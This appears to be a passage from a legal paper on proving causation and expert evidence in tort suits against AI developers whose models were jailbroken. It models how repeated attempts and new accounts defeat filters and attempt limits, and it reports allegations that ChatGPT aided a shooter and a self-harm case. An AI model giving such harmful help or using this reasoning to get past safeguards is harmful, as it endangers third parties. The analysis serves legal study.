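Before the jury hears expert testimony, the judge decides whether it is reliable enough to admit. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to screen testimony to cover engineers and other technical experts.

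FAR.AI's method would do fairly well on several of these points. FAR.AI published its definitions and the grader's error rates, and two people who labelled the same answers independently generally agreed. A claimant's expert could still fail the last requirement by using results about chemical weapons in a case about a stabbing, or results from July in a case about a conversation in March. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the "analytical gap" between it and the data is too large. An expert for either side who based a claim about all real users directly on 3,000 clean laboratory attempts would invite that objection.

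Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations to researchers would also help an expert prepare. They advise defining exactly what a test measures, checking that the requests are harmful, and reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each model. The committee that drafted the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 said that courts had often been wrong to treat the sufficiency of an expert's data as affecting only how much weight the jury gives the evidence. Lawyers often make that argument about the kinds of flaws these recommendations address.

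An expert may find it harder to test the actual product than to design the test. The developer may have replaced the model by the time of trial, and its terms of use probably forbid jailbreaking the current one, so the expert may need a court order for access to a preserved copy. FAR.AI removed some details of successful jailbreaks from its public report to prevent misuse. It offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers, but does not mention experts in private lawsuits.

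The claimant also needs an expert willing to testify, and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that one may be hard to find. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing organizations, and some of these founders probably still own shares in the developers. The organizations also depend on developers for access to their systems. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, a court should let a negligence claim reach the jury without expert evidence. Like the Restatement's malfunction rule, this proposal would help less in a jailbreak case.

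Many of the chatbot cases are in state courts, which Rule 702 does not govern. Many states have similar rules, and California judges also exclude expert opinions based on speculation.

### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer's own test results may be the best evidence in the case, but Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks lawsuits give developers a reason not to run the tests. A company that investigates a risk can later point to the investigation to show it was diligent. The record of that investigation may also help a victim prove what caused the injury, and it shows that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive not to investigate for decades.

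He considers the problem worse for AI because outsiders know much less than developers do. Regulators require or encourage many manufacturers to test dangerous products, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. Society therefore relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models, while the courts make those discoveries expensive.

The incentive can affect how a company releases a model. A victim may be able to use the developer's logs to prove that a criminal used a hosted model, but may never be able to show which model was involved if the criminal used a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits might therefore prefer to release open weights, even though doing so is more dangerous.

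Strict liability might help, because evidence of carelessness would matter less if the victim no longer had to prove that the company was careless. Ramakrishnan replies that such evidence would still increase punitive damages and, in practice, awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability would also make evidence about causation more damaging to the developer. Under a negligence rule, a company that chose the riskier release without a good reason would at least risk a jury holding that choice against it. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks compensation alone may give companies too little reason to be careful.

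The argument is persuasive about internal investigations, particularly of incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. It seems weaker for robustness testing before release. A developer cannot build a good filter without attacking it, and ignorance is a poor defence when the legal standard is what a careful company would have discovered. FAR.AI reached its results without relying on the developers' own tests, so a company that stopped testing might learn about its weaknesses from a public ranking instead.

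Test results can also protect a developer. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had undergone thorough testing and passed, and it cited its published scorecard. But that example supports a different version of Ramakrishnan's concern. A company that expects to show its results to a jury has a reason to choose tests it will pass, such as a fixed benchmark with one attempt per request, and to avoid months of adaptive attack. Liability might then make the results less informative without changing the amount of testing.

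Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to counter these incentives. They could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for and disclose the harm they caused, or that did not employ competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could penalize a company for leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer had used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Requiring developers to keep test records would also help, but only for tests they actually run.

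He doubts that such changes would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent parties checking their work. This is a change from 2024, when he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while the understanding of AI safety is still immature.

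His proposal would also improve the evidence in design cases. If an independent tester had to attack every major model adaptively before release, a developer could no longer choose the easier test, and a claimant would not have to persuade a reluctant expert to start testing from scratch. However, a tester who found no jailbreak in a month would not have shown that an attacker with more time would also fail.

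## Whether the safer design would have prevented the harm

The victim in the running example must also prove that the missing filter caused this particular injury. This means showing that the filter would have kept the dangerous help from this user, and that without the help the user would not have injured the victim. The victim can still lose on this point even if the filter stops nine jailbreaks in ten in every test.

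Henderson and colleagues observe that in lawsuits over deaths blamed on speech, "proving causation can be difficult". They add that a court might treat someone who devises an elaborate jailbreak as a superseding cause. That defence matters only if the safer design would have prevented the harm.

### More likely than not

In a civil case, the claimant generally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented the injury. The claimant recovers full damages if the chance is 51% and nothing if it is 49%.

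Texas's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires a claimant to prove both that there was a safer design and that the defect was a "producing cause" of the injury. A design can count as safer if it would have "significantly reduced the risk" of the injury. A filter that cut a determined user's chance of jailbreaking a model from nearly 100% to 70% might meet the first requirement but not the second.

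California requires a manufacturer to justify its design, but only after the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury. In Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois (1997), the California Supreme Court refused to shift the burden of proving causation to asbestos companies, although it recognized that workers exposed to several brands would always have difficulty meeting it. It did let them prove causation by showing that a company's product had contributed substantially to their risk of cancer. A victim's lawyer might ask for the same concession in a jailbreak case, but it would fit less well there, because asbestos exposure accumulates, while a filter would either have stopped the user or not.

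Car crashes are a closer comparison, because a carmaker can be liable for injuries in a crash it did not cause. In Soule, General Motors argued that the collision would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the car's design. The California Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge should have told jurors that a defect is not a cause of injuries the crash would have produced anyway, but it let the verdict stand.

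A defect often makes an injury worse without causing all of it. Section 16 of the 1998 Restatement, quoted in FindLaw's *Enhanced Injuries and the Restatement of Torts Third*, makes the seller liable for the added harm. Courts disagree about who must separate that harm from the rest. Under one approach, according to the blog Tort Report (2009), the claimant must separate them. Under the other, which the Restatement adopts, the claimant only has to prove that the defect was a substantial factor in making the injury worse. If nobody can separate the two, the seller pays for all the harm. Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's rule in an opinion by Justice Appel (2009), and New Jersey Courts' *Crashworthiness* (2001), a model jury instruction, also makes the manufacturer divide the damages.

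This rule could help a victim whose attacker would have struck anyway but did more damage with the assistant's help. It might apply to the Florida State University shooting. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that state authorities have said ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing and location. But the crash cases compare a worse injury with a milder one to the same person, so the widow who is suing would probably have to show that her husband would have survived an attack planned without that information.

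A doctrine called loss of chance goes further and allows compensation for a reduced chance of avoiding harm. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Washington's Supreme Court let the claim proceed even though he would probably have died either way. Courts that follow this approach often award a share of the damages equal to the chance lost, so if a safer design would have had a 30% chance of preventing a $1 million injury, the plaintiff would receive $300,000. That seems a sensible way to value a safeguard that only changes the odds of harm. However, courts have mostly confined the doctrine to medical malpractice. Massachusetts expressly limited it to those cases when it adopted the rule in Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), and Texas rejects it even in malpractice cases.

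### Replaying the conversation

Replaying the logged conversation gives the most direct evidence on whether the filter would have stopped this user. An expert runs the conversation many times through the system as it was that day and through the same system with the proposed filter, then compares how often each gives the harmful help. Because both systems receive the same conversation, differences between users cannot explain the result.

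Running each model once proves little because a model's answers vary. The original might give harmful help in only one run out of 500, which would make the user's result a rare one. The expert also needs enough runs to measure a low failure rate. If the alternative fails three times in 100 runs, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. With 30 failures in 1,000 runs, the range narrows to about 2% to 4.3%. As with any attack success rate, the accuracy of the figure also depends on how accurately the answers are graded.

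A replay is exact only until the two systems respond differently. If the alternative refuses at the sixth message, the user's real seventh message answers a reply that the alternative never gave. From there the expert has to estimate what the user would have done, perhaps by having testers of similar skill continue the conversation. Jurors should give that part of the evidence less weight.

Replay requires records that the victim seldom has.

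| What the expert needs | Why it matters | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings for randomness | A later version may refuse the same request | Developer |
| The filters, their thresholds and the response to a flag | A small change in a threshold can change the result | Developer |
| Hidden instructions and notes from earlier conversations | The model responded to these as well as to the visible messages | Developer, or the business that built the app |
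| Complete logs, including failed attempts | They show how long the user persisted | Developer, with a partial copy in the user's account |
| A working copy of the alternative | Without one there is nothing to compare | Claimant's expert, a competitor or the developer |

The AI Incident Database's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025) reports that Adam Raine's family found thousands of chat logs after his death. If he had injured a stranger, the stranger's family would not have had those logs. Even a full transcript leaves out the filters and the model itself, so the victim's lawyer should send the developer an early, detailed request to preserve everything in the table. A company generally has to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. But in federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records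 were unfavorable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that retired a model on its normal schedule, before anyone complained, would probably avoid that penalty.

Sometimes the alternative design is one the developer has already used. The Raine family says that OpenAI's earlier safeguards would have prevented the conversations about self-harm (Ostrovsky, 2025). If OpenAI still has the versions from before and after each change, an expert could test that claim by running the conversation logs through them.

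### One attempt and forty

Suppose, using invented figures, that in a replay each attempt succeeds 30% of the time on the original system and 3% of the time on the alternative. Out of 1,000 single attempts, 300 would succeed on the original and 30 on the alternative. If those 30 are all among the 300, the alternative would have prevented 270 of the 300 harms, or 90%.

This assumes that the alternative never fails on an attempt the original would have blocked. The assumption favors the developer. If the original would have blocked some of the alternative's 30 failures, the alternative must have stopped more than 270 of the original's 300. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) proves that, in general, the simple calculation gives a minimum. It also notes that courts have often asked whether the alleged cause at least doubled the risk, which is a cautious version of "more likely than not". The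 original is ten times as risky as the alternative, so the victim easily meets that test.

But the user in the running example kept trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.7^*n* on the original and 1 − 0.97^*n* on the alternative. The share of harms prevented is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.97^*n*) / (1 − 0.7^*n*)

| Attempts the user is willing to make | Success on the original | Success on the alternative | Harms prevented |
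|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 14% | 83% |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 73% |
| 22 | Nearly 100% | 49% | 51% |
| 23 | Nearly 100% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| 40 | Nearly 100% | 70% | 30% |

The probability that the safer design would have prevented the harm falls below half at 23 attempts. A filter that is ten times better on each attempt would therefore probably not have prevented harm by a user willing to make 40 attempts.

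For users who make 40 attempts, the original design is only about 1.4 times as risky as the alternative. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against concluding from a ratio below two that causation is unlikely, because the ratio normally sets only a minimum for the probability of causation. Here it also sets a maximum. Of 1,000 such users, nearly all would succeed on the original and about 704 on the alternative, so the alternative could have stopped at most about 296 of them.

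Small errors in the failure rate measured by the replay also matter more when users make more attempts. If the alternative's true failure rate were 1% rather than 3%, it would prevent 67% of harms by users who make 40 attempts. For prevention to be more likely than not, the victim needs a rate below about 1.7%, which an expert with only 100 runs could not distinguish from 3%.

The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. If a user learns from each refusal, the chance of success may rise with each attempt, which would push the figure for 40 attempts below 30%. But a user gains nothing by repeating an approach that doesn't work. In the extreme case, 30% of users have a method that always beats the original design, 3% have one that always beats the alternative, and everyone else always fails. The alternative then prevents 90% of the harms however long users keep trying. The expert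 should therefore replay the user's attempts in order to see whether they tend to fail together, which an average over unrelated prompts will not show.

### A filter with a limit on attempts

Suspending accounts after five attempts changes the result considerably. If the developer already had that limit, the better filter would have prevented about 83% of the harms, the table's figure for five attempts.

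If the developer had neither the filter nor the attempt limit, the victim can propose both as a single design. For a user willing to make 40 attempts, the filter alone prevents 30% of harms. The limit alone prevents only 17%, because 83% of users succeed within five attempts without the filter. Together they prevent 86%, because the filter makes early success unlikely and the limit takes away the later attempts. The combined design therefore comfortably meets the standard, which neither change would meet by itself.

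That result depends on the user staying suspended. Each new account allows another five attempts, so a user who opens five accounts could make 25, and the filter and limit together would then prevent only 47%. The victim may therefore need to propose a check on new accounts as well, and a jury would also have to weigh the drawbacks of that check and of locking out legitimate users by mistake.

The log from the victim's case can improve on these averages. If it shows that the user succeeded on the twelfth attempt, a five-attempt limit would have stopped that account without a new filter. If the user succeeded on the third, the limit alone would not have helped, and the filter's value depends on how many more attempts the user would have made. On these figures, the filter passes by itself if that number is 19 or fewer. A log that ends in success can't show the number, but the user's habits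 after earlier refusals are some evidence of it, as are the developer's records of when comparable users gave up.

### Help from somewhere else

Even if the safer design would have stopped the user, the developer can argue that the user would have found the same information in a library or on a website. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point about the Florida State University shooting, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", according to Legal Reader.

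Even a less than 50% chance that the user would have succeeded elsewhere can be enough to defeat the claim against the developer. In the example, the filter and limit would have denied the user help 86% of the time. If a user they stopped had a 42% chance of getting equally useful help elsewhere and going on to commit the crime, the overall chance of preventing the injury would be just below half.

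Still, even if the information is public, this user might not have found it, understood it and chosen the right parts. The user's persistence is evidence for both sides. A person who spends three weeks on a jailbreak is determined and might well have looked elsewhere. But spending three weeks extracting the answer from an assistant also suggests that it was not easy to find elsewhere. The user's search history may settle the question, particularly if it shows failed searches before the user turned to the assistant.

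How closely the crime follows the model's answer also matters. Henderson and colleagues imagine a killer who follows a model's instructions "almost exactly". Such a match is good evidence that the user relied on them, though other instructions might have worked just as well.

A safer design can also prevent a particular person's injury by delaying the attack. If the user would have needed another month to find the information, someone who happened to be nearby on the day of the attack would probably have been somewhere else a month later. A person the user had singled out cannot make that argument.

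### What models add to a novice's abilities

Researchers have tested a claim close to the developer's objection by comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. The internet-only group shows how often people succeed without the model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work, which found little difference between people with and without access to language models. Participants were 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading models with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

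With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The group with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. On the central estimate, a victim could attribute about 30% of successes to the model, well short of the standard. At the top of the range, the share would be about 62%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which weakens the argument that the model was indispensable.

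Computer-based work gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours, so the internet group did not simply run out of time. If accuracy is a fair stand-in for success, the model accounts for about 76% of the correct answers in the group that used it, and more than half even at the bottom of the range.

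The two results are compatible. A correct answer may be most of what someone needs for work on a computer, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. A victim of hacking may therefore find causation easier to prove than a victim of a crime that required difficult physical work. But both studies concern biology, and applying them to fraud or a stabbing would be a guess. Models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025, when those used in the laboratory trial were current, so the trial probably understates how much a jailbroken model could help now.

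Neither average is enough to decide an individual case. The user in the running example did cause an injury, and jurors will want to know what this person could do without help. A chemistry graduate may have needed nothing from the assistant. But if the user's notes show weeks of confusion that ended on the day of the jailbreak, those notes are much better evidence for the victim than any average.

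### Turning to a weaker model

The developer can also argue that the user would have switched to a competitor's assistant or downloaded an open-weight model. This is harder to dismiss, because some rival services are much easier to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's comparison showed. Hong and colleagues' trial does not test this argument, because its comparison group had no access to any models. A direct test would need a third group restricted to weaker models.

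An expert can test the alternatives the developer names by putting the user's requests to the weaker model as it stood at the time. A specialist can then judge whether its answers would have been good enough to cause the same harm. A similar answer with a serious mistake might have left the user with nothing that worked. The developer should also have to explain why this user would have switched. Running a capable open-weight model takes suitable hardware and some skill, and many people know only one or two assistants. The developer's argument is much stronger if the user already had accounts with several assistants and had tried the same request on each.

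Taken to its conclusion, though, the argument would let careless companies protect one another from liability. If five developers all had poor filters, each could say the user would have gone to one of the other four, and no victim could recover from any of them. Courts faced a related problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They generally hold whoever negligently started either fire liable, even though the house would have burned without it. The comparison is imperfect because both fires reached the house, whereas the other four assistants gave this user nothing. But that difference seems to favor the victim, since the developer being sued supplied the help the user relied on. A court has good reason to demand solid evidence before excusing that developer because a rival might have done the same.
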